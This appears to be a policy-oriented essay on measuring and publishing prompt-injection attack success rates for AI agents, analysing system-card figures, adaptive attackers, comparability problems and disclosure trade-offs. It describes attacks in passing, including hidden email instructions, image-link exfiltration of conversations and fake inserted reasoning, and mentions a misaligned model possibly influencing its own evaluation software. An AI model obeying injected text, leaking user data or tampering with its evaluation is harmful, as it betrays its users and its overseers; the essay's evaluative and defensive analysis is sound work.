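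A developer can produce a flattering attack success rate without lying, because it chooses the scenarios, the attackers, the number of attempts and which results to release. Hayum and colleagues cite a study of 12 defenses, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in static tests but above 90% against adaptive attackers.

Outsiders usually can't check a developer's figure. The Federation of American Scientists complains that AI companies advertise safety based on internal testing but don't release evaluations that others could reproduce. Companies also forbid some kinds of outside testing and can close a researcher's account. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, whose authors include the computer scientists Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan, lists three obstacles to safer systems: outside evaluators lack legal protection, there is no culture of reporting flaws, and there are too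 few ways to report them, such as bug bounties.

Anthropic even used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence such software, but judged the risk small because it had seen no sign of dangerous goals in the model. VentureBeat concluded that buyers shouldn't rely on the vendor's data alone.

Public competitions are one way to get figures that a developer hasn't chosen. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that static benchmarks give a false sense of security because their attacks never adapt. Zou was speaking for Gray Swan's attack platform, which had earlier run a month-long contest on 50 agents built with models from ten laboratories. Participants made more than 2 million attempts and caused about 60,000 policy violations, a success rate of at most 3% per attempt. They also made every agent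 violate a policy at least once, so Zou could equally report that attacks succeeded against 100% of agents. Some of the policies concerned matters other than prompt injection, such as limits on the discounts a support agent may offer.

Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, depending on the model. This is a practical reason for outside testing, because a tester who attacks many products with the same methods can see which weaknesses they share, unlike a developer that tests only its own product. An independent tester could also cover agents whose developers publish nothing, which is most of those in the Index.

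However, independent testers have their own interests. Gray Swan works with the developers whose models it tests, and its case for open competitions also promotes its own platform. Snyk, another security company, sells protection against the risks it measures. In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, Hofer, Fischer and Baader say AI security lacks comprehensive third-party evaluation and present Snyk's evaluation as a remedy.

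Testers also depend on developers for access. They can pay to use a public model, but only the developer can let them test it before release or turn off its safeguards for comparison. If developers can withdraw that access after a bad result, testers have a reason to be lenient. The case for independent publication is strongest when someone other than the developer pays the tester and guarantees access.

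### Report something other than a rate

A public attack success rate can be accurate and independent but still give buyers little information about their own agents. Hayum and colleagues argue that risk isn't a property of the model, because two agents built on the same model can differ radically. They list ten things that determine an agent's risk, including what it is allowed to read and do, whether its actions can be undone, and when a human has to approve them.

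An agent's architecture can prevent harm even when an attack fools the model. In an example from Hayum and colleagues, an agent plans its work before it reads anything untrusted. It will open Bob's email, write a reply saying the user is coming to the meeting, and send it to Bob. A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step to this plan, but it can still trick the model into extracting the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To prevent this, a design called CaMeL records where each piece of data came from. Before the reply goes out, ordinary code checks the address against a rule, such as a list of approved contacts, and blocks the message if the address breaks the rule.

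An attacker might fool that model every time and never receive an email, so a buyer would learn more from a description of the check than from how often the model is fooled. But people write the rules and can leave gaps. For instance, a false sentence in a summary may not break any rule that code can check.

TAIRC would replace the single rate with a record of how far each attack got. A model may repeat the attacker's text, propose a forbidden action, attempt it but be blocked by a control, or complete it. A report that counts all four as successes doesn't distinguish a harmless sentence from a stolen file. TAIRC's preferred measure is the greatest authority that an attacker managed to use. This is useful to a buyer worried about a single disastrous event, but the result would be the same for an agent that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in a million.

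Simulated tests can also misjudge the risk in either direction. To attack an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an outsider has to start the agent, get it to read their text, deceive the model and then do damage with whatever access the agent has. Many such agents start automatically only for trusted contributors, and their default access key covers a single project. A simulation that skips these barriers overstates the danger. If an attack deceives the model 30% of the time but only one agent in fifty lets a stranger start it, the attack works about 0.6% of the time across all such agents.

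Other simulations leave out the feature that makes an attack possible. In 2023 a security researcher showed that a hidden instruction could make a chatbot write an image link with the user's conversation inside its address. The chat program fetched the image automatically, and the request carried the conversation to the attacker. A test that monitored only the model's tool calls would have missed the attack. A reproducible report of an attack on a real system avoids both errors if it includes the exact versions, the agent's permissions and the attempts that failed. But it covers only one system, so it can't show whether agents in general are getting safer.

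Hofer and colleagues would measure security by the resources an attack requires. They compare this to cryptography, where "more secure" roughly means that the best known attack takes more computing. Nobody can prove that a model will never make a dangerous tool call, but a tester can measure how hard it is to cause one. Snyk's attacker is a language model with a fixed budget. It writes an injection, a second model judges how far the agent complied, and the test rewinds to the same point so the attacker can try an improved version.

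The result is still an attack success rate, which Hofer and colleagues use as a sign of how much effort an attack takes. They combine it with the harm that the attack would do, on a scale from 0 to 9:

$$\text{risk}=\left\lceil 1000\times\min(2.5\times\text{success rate},\ 1)\times\frac{\text{impact}}{9}\right\rceil$$

Because of the factor of 2.5, the score stops rising once an attack works 40% of the time. Hofer and colleagues care most about differences at low rates, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. An agent that always falls for an attack with an impact of 3 scores 334. An agent that falls for an attack with an impact of 9 only 14% of the time scores 350, so it is rated slightly riskier, although it would look far safer by success rate alone.

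Snyk's method therefore supplements success rates. It also relies on Snyk's judgment of impact, which a buyer may not share. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that a score can be low either because the model resisted the attack or because the attack would have had little impact. If a developer published the success rate and the impact separately, buyers could apply their own weights.

Developers could report real attacks instead of simulated ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a technical system for overseeing agents as they run, intervening when something goes wrong and reporting incidents. Such reports would reveal harm that simulations didn't cover, but only after someone had suffered it, and they would leave out any hijacking that nobody noticed.

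### What divides the positions

Buyers can reward the more secure product only if competing products' attack success rates are comparable. Standard rules might make them comparable for agents that do similar work on the same surface. If they can't, the lemons argument fails, because published rates would leave buyers as uncertain as before.

The argument for sharing success rates privately depends on whether attackers could easily get the same information themselves. If they can identify the weakest agent with a few dozen test emails, keeping the rates secret protects nobody. Secrecy is more useful if testing is slow, expensive or likely to expose the attacker.

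Supporters and opponents of publication also disagree about how developers would respond. Hayum and colleagues expect public records to push developers to compete on security, while opponents assume that a public number will push them towards easier tests. Both could happen at once, and large developers might compete on their published rates while smaller ones publish nothing.

Vulnerability reports, bug bounties and incident-reporting rules already reveal some weaknesses. If these sources give buyers enough information to choose between products, a new reporting duty would add cost for little benefit. Some companies doubt that the information is sufficient. Wallsten and Oh Lam list Lockheed Martin among those asking for an AI vulnerability database modeled on CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

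The remaining disagreement is over who should measure attack success rates. A developer knows its safeguards and can test an agent before release, but it benefits from reporting a low rate. An outside tester has less reason to understate the rate, but may be able to test only what the developer allows.

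## Whether published rates can be compared

Anthropic's system cards are useful for checking whether a lower attack success rate reliably means an agent is harder to hijack. They report results for the same models on several tests, often with the counts behind the percentages, so readers can see how much a given model's rate varies with other factors.

### Attempts and scenarios

In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a coding test with an automated attacker called Shade, made by Gray Swan. Shade got 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's injection detector running, 2.05% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios, or 45%. A buyer who compared one company's per-attempt rate with another's per-scenario rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of 22.

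The two figures together show that the weakness is concentrated in certain scenarios, which neither figure shows alone. If all 40 scenarios had been equally easy to break, the 164 successful attacks would have been spread across about 39 of them. Instead, 22 scenarios held through all 200 attempts, and the other 18 broke about nine times each on average. A customer would want to know which scenarios broke.

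VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes the per-scenario rate as the stricter measure. That rate is more useful to a company that expects a persistent attacker. The per-attempt rate better estimates the risk from a criminal who sends everyone one email and moves on.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the detector lowered the per-attempt rate for the older Opus 4.8 on desktop tasks from 7.14% to 5.11%, while the number of breached scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14. The extra scenario could easily be chance, but a company required to publish only one rate could pick the one that improved.

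Success counts can also include repeats of the same attack, because an attacker who finds a trick that works can send it again with small changes. Those 164 successes could be 164 different attacks or a handful used many times. Gray Swan removes duplicates when it builds its fixed benchmark, but Anthropic gives no count of distinct attacks for Shade.

### Two tests with different winners

Gray Swan's fixed benchmark is a set of attacks that contest participants wrote and that worked on several models. Of the models Anthropic has reported, Fable 5.1 resists these attacks best. An attacker succeeded against it 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. On the July version of the benchmark, an attacker succeeded against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 5.9% of the time within 15 attempts. A buyer with only these figures would choose Fable 5.1.

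A buyer who saw only the Shade coding test results would choose Sonnet 5. Without the detector, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 0.3% against Sonnet 5. With it, the rates were 2.05% and 0.09%.

Anthropic attributes almost the whole gap to a safeguard unrelated to prompt injection. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that screen for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one of them blocks a request, an older model can answer instead. Coding scenarios set off the cybersecurity classifier so often that the older Opus 4.8 supplied 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

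The 369 requests don't show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune or that the fallback worsens its score, because they weren't a random sample. The classifier selected which requests to pass on, and it may have passed on the more dangerous ones. The rate with fallbacks is the right one for a customer, since that is how the product behaves, but it shouldn't be used to compare models because it mostly measures Opus 4.8.

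Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade, with longer training and a wider variety of attacks. The table gives per-attempt rates for both versions on the same 40 scenarios, with thinking on.

| Model | Original attacker, no detector | Original attacker, detector on | Stronger attacker, no detector | Stronger attacker, detector on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
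| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 has a lower attack success rate than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker but a higher one against the stronger attacker. Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate in three columns, but Fable 5.1 has the lowest in the last, which combines the stronger attacker with a detector that customers get. Counted by scenario, the stronger attacker breached at least 35 of the 40 for each model, even with the detector on.

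Fable 5.1's weakest area also differs between the tests. On the fixed benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for desktop tasks, 0.3% for coding and zero for connected tools. Against Shade, the model did far worse on coding than on desktop tasks, where only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. The overall rate of 1.0% on the fixed benchmark depends on how many scenarios of each kind Gray Swan included. If half had been desktop tasks, the overall rate would have been about 2%.

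### Why the attacker matters so much

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study of 12 defenses that Hayum and colleagues cite, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had already shown that a defense can do well against known attacks and still fail against attacks tuned to it. They tuned their attacks to each defense, using methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, and defeated most of the defenses.

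Rates for newer models also depend on the attacker's strength. With the same model and scenarios, the stronger version of Shade raised the rate against Opus 5 without the detector from 2.68% to 90.93%. Something similar happened in desktop tests in February. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that attacks by the original desktop attacker had success rates of zero against both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with extended thinking on. Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker because the old test was no longer informative. The new attacker's single-attempt success rate was 17.8% against Opus 4.6 and 28.0% against Opus 4.5.

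A rate near zero can come from a strong product or a weak test, and the number alone doesn't show which. This is the best argument for requiring adaptive tests, but their results are harder to compare across companies. Anthropic uses Shade, an attacker that Gray Swan trains on earlier Claude models and runs unchanged on new ones. OpenAI uses its own attacker, GPT-Red. If OpenAI reports 0.21% against GPT-Red and Anthropic reports 2.05% against Shade, the difference may be due more to the attackers than to the agents.

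A fairer comparison would give one attacker the same budget to learn against each product, as Snyk does in its tests. The attacks on the two products would then differ, but the effort behind them would be similar. Running one company's attacker on the other's product wouldn't make the rates comparable, because that attacker would have practiced on different models.

Fixed benchmarks have a milder form of the same bias. Participants in Gray Swan's contests tailor their attacks to the target models, so those models tend to do worse when Gray Swan later reuses the attacks. Anthropic now excludes contest targets from its comparison. In July it included one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but warned that the score wasn't directly comparable.

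### One model, two dates

In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, it put the figure at 4.8%, although the model had not changed.

At least two things had changed. Gray Swan's benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic had begun testing with its misuse classifiers on, so that fallbacks counted. Anthropic doesn't separate the two effects. The new attacks probably explain part of the rise, because the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also went up, from 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's July card to 27.0% in OpenAI's later figure, which used a larger set of Gray Swan's attacks.

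Comparing rates from before and after the revision can mislead readers about progress. A reader who compared Opus 5's 2.0% in the July card with Fable 5.1's 1.0% in the September card would conclude that the attacker's chances had halved. On the September benchmark, they fell by about four-fifths, from 4.8% to 1.0%. Here, comparing across cards understates the newer model's improvement, but in another case it could as easily overstate it.

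Some revisions come from mistakes. Gray Swan found that its runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a change in the API had switched it on by default. Opus 5's reported per-attempt rate on the desktop without thinking rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% after the correction, about nine times as high. Fallbacks may also account for some of that increase.

A change in grading can also change the published rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 with the same number of attempts, after working with Gray Swan to correct the grading. Anthropic had also stopped reporting attacks in which the user is the attacker, so the two figures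 may not cover the same cases.

Rates with the same label can measure different things. Opus 4.8's attack success rate in the browser test "with safeguards" was 0.5% in May and 0.08% in July, although its rate without safeguards was 31.5% both times. The July figure is for auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of protections. The test's denominator has also changed. In February, Anthropic divided successes by the number of injections the model had viewed, since an agent can't fall for an injection on a page it never opens. By July, Anthropic had switched to environments in which the agent always encounters the attack.

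These changes don't look like an attempt to mislead. Anthropic discloses most of them in the cards and usually reruns older models on the new test, which is how a reader can find out that a rate of 2.0% on the old test became 4.8% on the new one.

The benchmark allows one fairly good comparison between companies. Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts on 1,804 of Gray Swan's attacks, and OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a similar set. Astra had its safeguards enabled, while Fable 5.1 ran without the protections Anthropic designed for prompt injection, which should have favored Astra. So Fable 5.1 is probably more resistant to attacks of this kind, unless the contest participants aimed more of them at OpenAI's models.

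### Converting one attempt into many

Companies report success within one, ten, 15, 100 or 200 attempts, and it would be convenient to convert between them. The textbook method assumes that every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and that attempts are independent. An attacker fails *k* times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

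By this formula, an attacker who succeeds against Opus 4.6 17.8% of the time with one desktop attempt should succeed 78.6% of the time with about eight attempts, and be almost certain to succeed with 200. Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200 attempts. The formula's predictions are also too high in other tests, by amounts that vary a lot.

| Model and test | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
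|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark, September | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 are those in The Decoder, from before the regrading, and the July figures for Sol are Anthropic's.

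The formula fails because scenarios differ. Suppose half the scenarios break on 20% of attempts and the other half never break. The average rate for one attempt is 10%, and the formula predicts 65% within ten attempts. But ten attempts break 89% of the first half and none of the second, which makes 45% overall. The correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario and then averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

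Here $p_i$ is the success rate in scenario *i* and *n* is the number of scenarios. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so the curve flattens as $p_i$ rises. The average of the values on such a curve is never higher than the curve's value at the average $p_i$. The simple formula therefore always overestimates when the $p_i$ differ and *k* is more than one.

Opus 4.6's results fit this explanation well. Anthropic's later cards describe 14 desktop scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. If attacks never succeed in three scenarios and succeed on an average of 22.7% of attempts in the other 11, the success rate for one attempt is 17.8%, and the rate over repeated attempts cannot exceed 78.6%. The 57.1% with safeguards on is eight out of 14.

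The formula can instead come out too low if the attacker learns from earlier attempts, because *p* then rises. Shade does refine its attacks, which makes it more striking that in some scenarios none of its 200 attempts succeeded. In real use, an attacker may not get 200 attempts, because failures can reveal the attack.

No standard correction would make the formula reliable for converting a single-attempt rate into a rate for repeated attempts. The formula gives 38% for both Opus 4.5 within ten attempts and Sol within 15, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 20.0% respectively. Readers can't work out from a single-attempt rate how often a persistent attacker would succeed, so a company has to measure and report that separately.

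### What a zero rules out

In July, Opus 5 faced ten attack attempts in each of 129 browser environments with auto mode on, and none of the 1,290 succeeded. Results like this easily become headlines, such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" for such cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

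$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,290 attempts, the upper limit is 0.23%.

The 0.23% limit treats ten attempts in one environment as ten independent pieces of evidence, which overstates the evidence. If the first attempt in an environment fails, the second will probably fail too, as Opus 4.6's desktop results suggest. Counting environments instead gives 3 divided by 129, so attacks might succeed within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of such environments. For a single attempt, the limit is between 0.23% and 2.3%, depending on how similar the attempts in an environment are.

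The safeguards clearly stop most of these attacks, since none succeeded with auto mode on. Without safeguards, Anthropic found that 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, about 48 in total, across 11 of the 129 environments. If auto mode had made no difference, the chance of seeing no successes would have been roughly one in 100,000, even counting by environment rather than by attempt.

The test result doesn't rule out an attack success rate that would matter at scale. A rate of 0.2%, which is consistent with the result, would produce 2,000 hijackings in a million encounters with an injected web page. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a success.

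The rule of three also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, which is the weaker assumption. Anthropic took the attacks in the September version of the browser test from testing against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models, so none were designed to get past auto mode on Opus 5. A score of zero can depend heavily on the attacker, as it did for the two Opus models that scored zero against the first desktop attacker.

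A reported rate of zero can also stop being accurate when another part of the product changes. In July, no browser attack succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 with auto mode on. In September, with fallbacks included, Anthropic reported one success against Fable 5, which is the same model with stricter misuse safeguards. That attack succeeded after the session had fallen back to Opus 4.8. One success in 1,100 attempts is still a very low rate and is statistically compatible with the earlier zero, but a customer could not have learned about the fallback by analyzing the July result.

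Small tests also leave wide margins of error on rates above zero. Opus 4.6's 78.6% on the desktop means 11 breached scenarios out of 14, if the test had the same 14 as later ones, and the 95% interval is about 49% to 95%. In 2,800 desktop attempts each, attacks succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. A league table would rank the two models on that difference, which Anthropic itself describes as indistinguishable from noise.

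### From a rate to a risk

Suppose all these problems were solved and two agents had perfectly comparable rates. A buyer still couldn't tell which was the greater risk. The expected yearly loss depends on two more quantities:

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{attacks the agent reads}\times\text{success rate}\times\text{average loss per hijacking}$$

A hypothetical shopping agent browses the open web and can spend money. It reads 200 injected pages a year, 0.5% of the injections work, and each success costs its owner $5,000, so the expected loss is $5,000 a year (200 × 0.005 × $5,000). A second agent drafts replies to messages from colleagues but can't send them. It reads two injections a year, 10% of them work, and each success costs $50 in wasted time, so the expected loss is $10 a year. The shopping agent's expected loss is 500 times as large even though its attack success rate is one-twentieth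 as high.

Published tests deliberately don't measure how often agents encounter attacks. Anthropic's browser tests ensure that the agent sees the attack, whereas most pages in ordinary use contain none. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic expects real-world attack success rates on the desktop to be lower than those it measured. That's plausible for typical attackers, but the rate for a skilled attacker with a specific target could be closer to the test result.

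Consequences also vary within a test. Anthropic checked the browser attacks that succeeded on its models in September and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), but that rate is less alarming than it would be if the attacks had emptied bank accounts.

The success rate is still useful. Of the three factors, it's the one the developer controls most directly, and a buyer who knows the other two needs it to finish the calculation. A buyer choosing between two agents for the same job, with the same permissions, can often treat exposure and consequences as roughly equal and compare rates alone, but this doesn't work for agents doing different jobs.

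### What a figure needs beside it

A success rate that others could interpret would need to come with at least the following:

- the product, the model version and the date, along with settings such as thinking and any other model that may answer in its place
- which safeguards were on, and whether customers get them by default, as an option or not at all
- the surface, the tools the agent had and the points at which a human had to approve an action
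- what counted as success, who or what judged it, and whether an attack that the agent reported to its user still counted
- whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, which models the attacker had practiced on, whether it had seen the test scenarios, and whether the developer had trained the product against it
- the number of scenarios, attempts and successes, with both the per-attempt and the per-scenario rate, and whether attempts that the agent never read are in the total
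- results for each surface and each level of harm, before any averaging
- the previous model's result on the same test, and a note of what changed since the last report

The date of a published rate matters because the model it describes may soon be replaced. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1, so a buyer who relied on that card's figures in December would be using figures for a superseded model.

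Even a complete list wouldn't make every pair of rates comparable. It would show readers when two rates aren't, which the bare percentages don't.

Supporters of publication reply that a figure useless for comparing companies can still show whether one company is improving. Results in the July card support this. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 through the same tests, without safeguards and with thinking on. The per-attempt rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding and from 7.14% to 0.54% on the desktop, and the browser rate fell by a similar proportion. Differences in definition can't explain drops this large in all three settings.

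The measured trend depends on the strength of the attacker, however. In September's coding test with the stronger version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack went through it. Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate was 56.87%, so attacks must have succeeded on roughly 90% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered. Opus 5's rate in the same test was 90.93%. The comparison is rough, because a classifier chose which requests went to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 also had fallbacks. Still, the large improvement in resistance to coding attacks that Anthropic measured in July seems to have mostly disappeared against the stronger attacker. Readers can see this only because Anthropic published both tests and the share of requests that fell back to the older model.

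## Whether publishing a rate helps attackers

A published success rate is about as hard for an attacker to interpret as it is for a buyer. The figure comes from someone else's attacks, and a different attacker can reverse the ranking of two models, as happened in Anthropic's tests with two versions of Shade. But an attacker can often use rougher information than a buyer needs, so publishing rates may still help criminals even though the rates are hard to compare.

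A developer can publish an overall attack success rate, a rate for each surface, a description of the attacks that worked, or the payloads themselves, and these differ greatly in how much work they save an attacker. Much of the argument still treats disclosure as a single act. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, called this an oversimplification, because people who favor disclosure don't want to reveal every detail.

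### What an attacker learns from each layer of detail

Publishing an overall rate could spare an attacker the work of testing products to find the weakest, but that work may be small. Suppose a malicious email hijacks one agent 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. An attacker can open an account with each and send each one 20 test emails. The weaker agent will be hijacked more often in about 97% of such tests, so keeping the rates secret adds only 40 emails to the attacker's work.

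The closer two agents' rates are, the more tests an attacker needs to tell which agent is weaker. To rank agents with rates of 2% and 1% correctly 95% of the time, the attacker needs about 800 test emails for each. Choosing the weaker one then brings only ten more hijackings per thousand users. Publishing the rates therefore saves the most testing when the attacker has little to gain from the choice, unless they attack millions of users at once.

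The attacker also learns from the test emails how well their own email works, which they couldn't learn from any published rate. A criminal who sends the same email to everyone doesn't need to choose between the two agents, because the email will reach users of both.

A rate for each surface is more useful to an attacker with a particular victim in mind. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues measured a success rate of 16.2% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it operated a computer by mouse and keyboard, and 8.9% when it used connected tools. An attacker whose victim used the model for both would learn to place the injection on a web page rather than in a tool's output. Without the published rates, the attacker would need roughly 110 trials on each surface to find this out, and computer-use trials are slow to set up. The rates don't help if the victim's agent only works within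 an email account.

Publishing separate rates with and without safeguards also shows attackers how much the safeguards contribute. An attacker whose injection fails usually can't see whether the model ignored it or a classifier caught it. In Anthropic's browser figures for Fable 5.1, the rate fell to zero with both classifiers on, so an attacker can tell that the classifiers are worth studying. Someone with access to both the API and the finished product could learn the same thing by trying one injection on each.

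A list of the scenarios in which attacks succeeded would be more sensitive than a rate. If the list named the 18 coding scenarios that Shade breached, a customer could use it to decide which tasks to keep away from the agent, but an attacker could use it to skip most of Shade's 8,000 attempts.

Descriptions of general methods seem to help attackers only a little. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, inserting fake reasoning that the model might mistake for its own, worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The comparison is rough, because participants chose their own strategies and the skilled ones may have preferred some over others. A description of a specific hole in a specific product can help much more. Once someone has explained that a chat program fetches images automatically and so leaks any data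 in their addresses, a competent programmer can build the attack.

Payloads save attackers the most work by far. About one attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest. When the organizers reran successful attacks against the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker with a payload that had already beaten Opus 4.5 would therefore have succeeded about a hundred times as often as the average participant, at least in the same scenario and until Anthropic changed the model.

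| What the developer publishes | What it saves the attacker | What it would take to find out by probing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | Choosing between products | Tens of trials if the gap is wide, hundreds or more if it is narrow |
| Rate for each surface | Choosing where to place the injection | About a hundred trials per surface for a twofold gap |
| Scenarios that broke | Looking for the weakest tasks | Thousands of trials |
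| General method | Some failed drafts | Little, since most general methods are already public |
| Payload | Writing and testing the attack | Hundreds of skilled attempts against a resistant model |

The trial counts assume that the attacker can test the product freely. This is realistic for an agent that anyone can subscribe to, but much less so for one that runs inside a bank.

### Swire's model of hidden defenses

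In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) tried to work out when disclosure helps security and when secrecy does. Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, yet an army would never publish a map of its minefields.

An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains the idea with a house protected by a pit covered in leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but one who survives won't fall in again and may tell friends where the pit is or post its location online. The secret protects the house only while each attack is like a first attack, so it loses value as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each and share what they learn.

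A defender can restore some of the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks. Hidden cameras stay secret longer, because a burglar can walk past one without learning that it exists. Swire therefore thought surveillance was the clearest case for secrecy.

Attackers of consumer agents work under conditions close to those in which Swire favors openness. An attacker can try an injection thousands of times on a private account, see what the agent does and post the results to a forum. In *Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Aitel (2004) made a similar point about ordinary software, which an attacker can run as often as necessary. Swire replied that this doesn't hold when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker doesn't have continuous access.

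Consumer agents do run on someone else's system, but the developer sells continuous access to them. The developer can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, which makes probing harder but doesn't prevent it. Swire's exception fits a company's internal agent better, because an outsider may not know what tools that agent has or when it asks for approval, and a failed injection could alert the security team. The company has good reason to hide these details, but they don't appear in a success rate that the developer measured on its standard product.

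The comparison with a pit also overstates how much a success rate reveals. A rate measures how strong a defense is but doesn't show where the gaps are. It is closer to another of Swire's examples, a high wall that attackers can see from far away, so that they can judge whether an attack is worth trying. A low published rate might likewise discourage attackers. A high one would show them that the defense is weak, but attackers who can test the agent themselves don't need a published rate to learn that.

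Swire was less sure how much attackers learn from each attempt, and agreed on Shostack's security blog that this is often hard to estimate. Swire also considered the suggestion that hackers need only adequate information because they can keep trying until something works, and wrote that there is less reason not to disclose to the extent that this is true. An attacker who can start with a rough guess and correct it by trial and error gains little from a precise official figure.

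Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent questions. A developer whose agent has a high attack success rate would lose customers by publishing it even if no attacker ever read it. Such a developer's claim that publication would help criminals may be correct, but it needs separate support, such as an account of what criminals would learn from the rate that a week of testing wouldn't show them.

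### Why AI may differ from software

Swire's case for openness also depends on defenders being able to use what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking whether defenders could do so. In 2019, OpenAI had held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics argued, much as software researchers do, that attackers would get the technology anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

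Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. In their account, the benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Those who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The benefit to defenders depends mainly on whether a good solution exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

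Software does well by these standards. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with door locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key, which opens every door, from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

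Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to resemble the lock problem. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. That attack exploits people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no vendor can patch. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

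They were concerned with people using AI to cause harm, whereas in a prompt injection the AI system is the target. Their framework still applies, with mixed results. Like the master key flaw, the weakness is fundamental to the design, and both David C and Gavish doubt that anyone will remove it entirely. But a partial fix is much easier to distribute, because a developer that hosts its own agent can turn on a better classifier for every user at once. Companies that built their own agents through the API may not receive it.

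The framework also separates the layers of detail fairly clearly. Someone with almost no skill can copy a payload, and a moderately skilled attacker can write one from a good description. Anybody can understand a success rate, but it isn't enough to carry out an attack, and attackers could estimate it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasons for caution therefore apply much more strongly to publishing payloads than to publishing rates.

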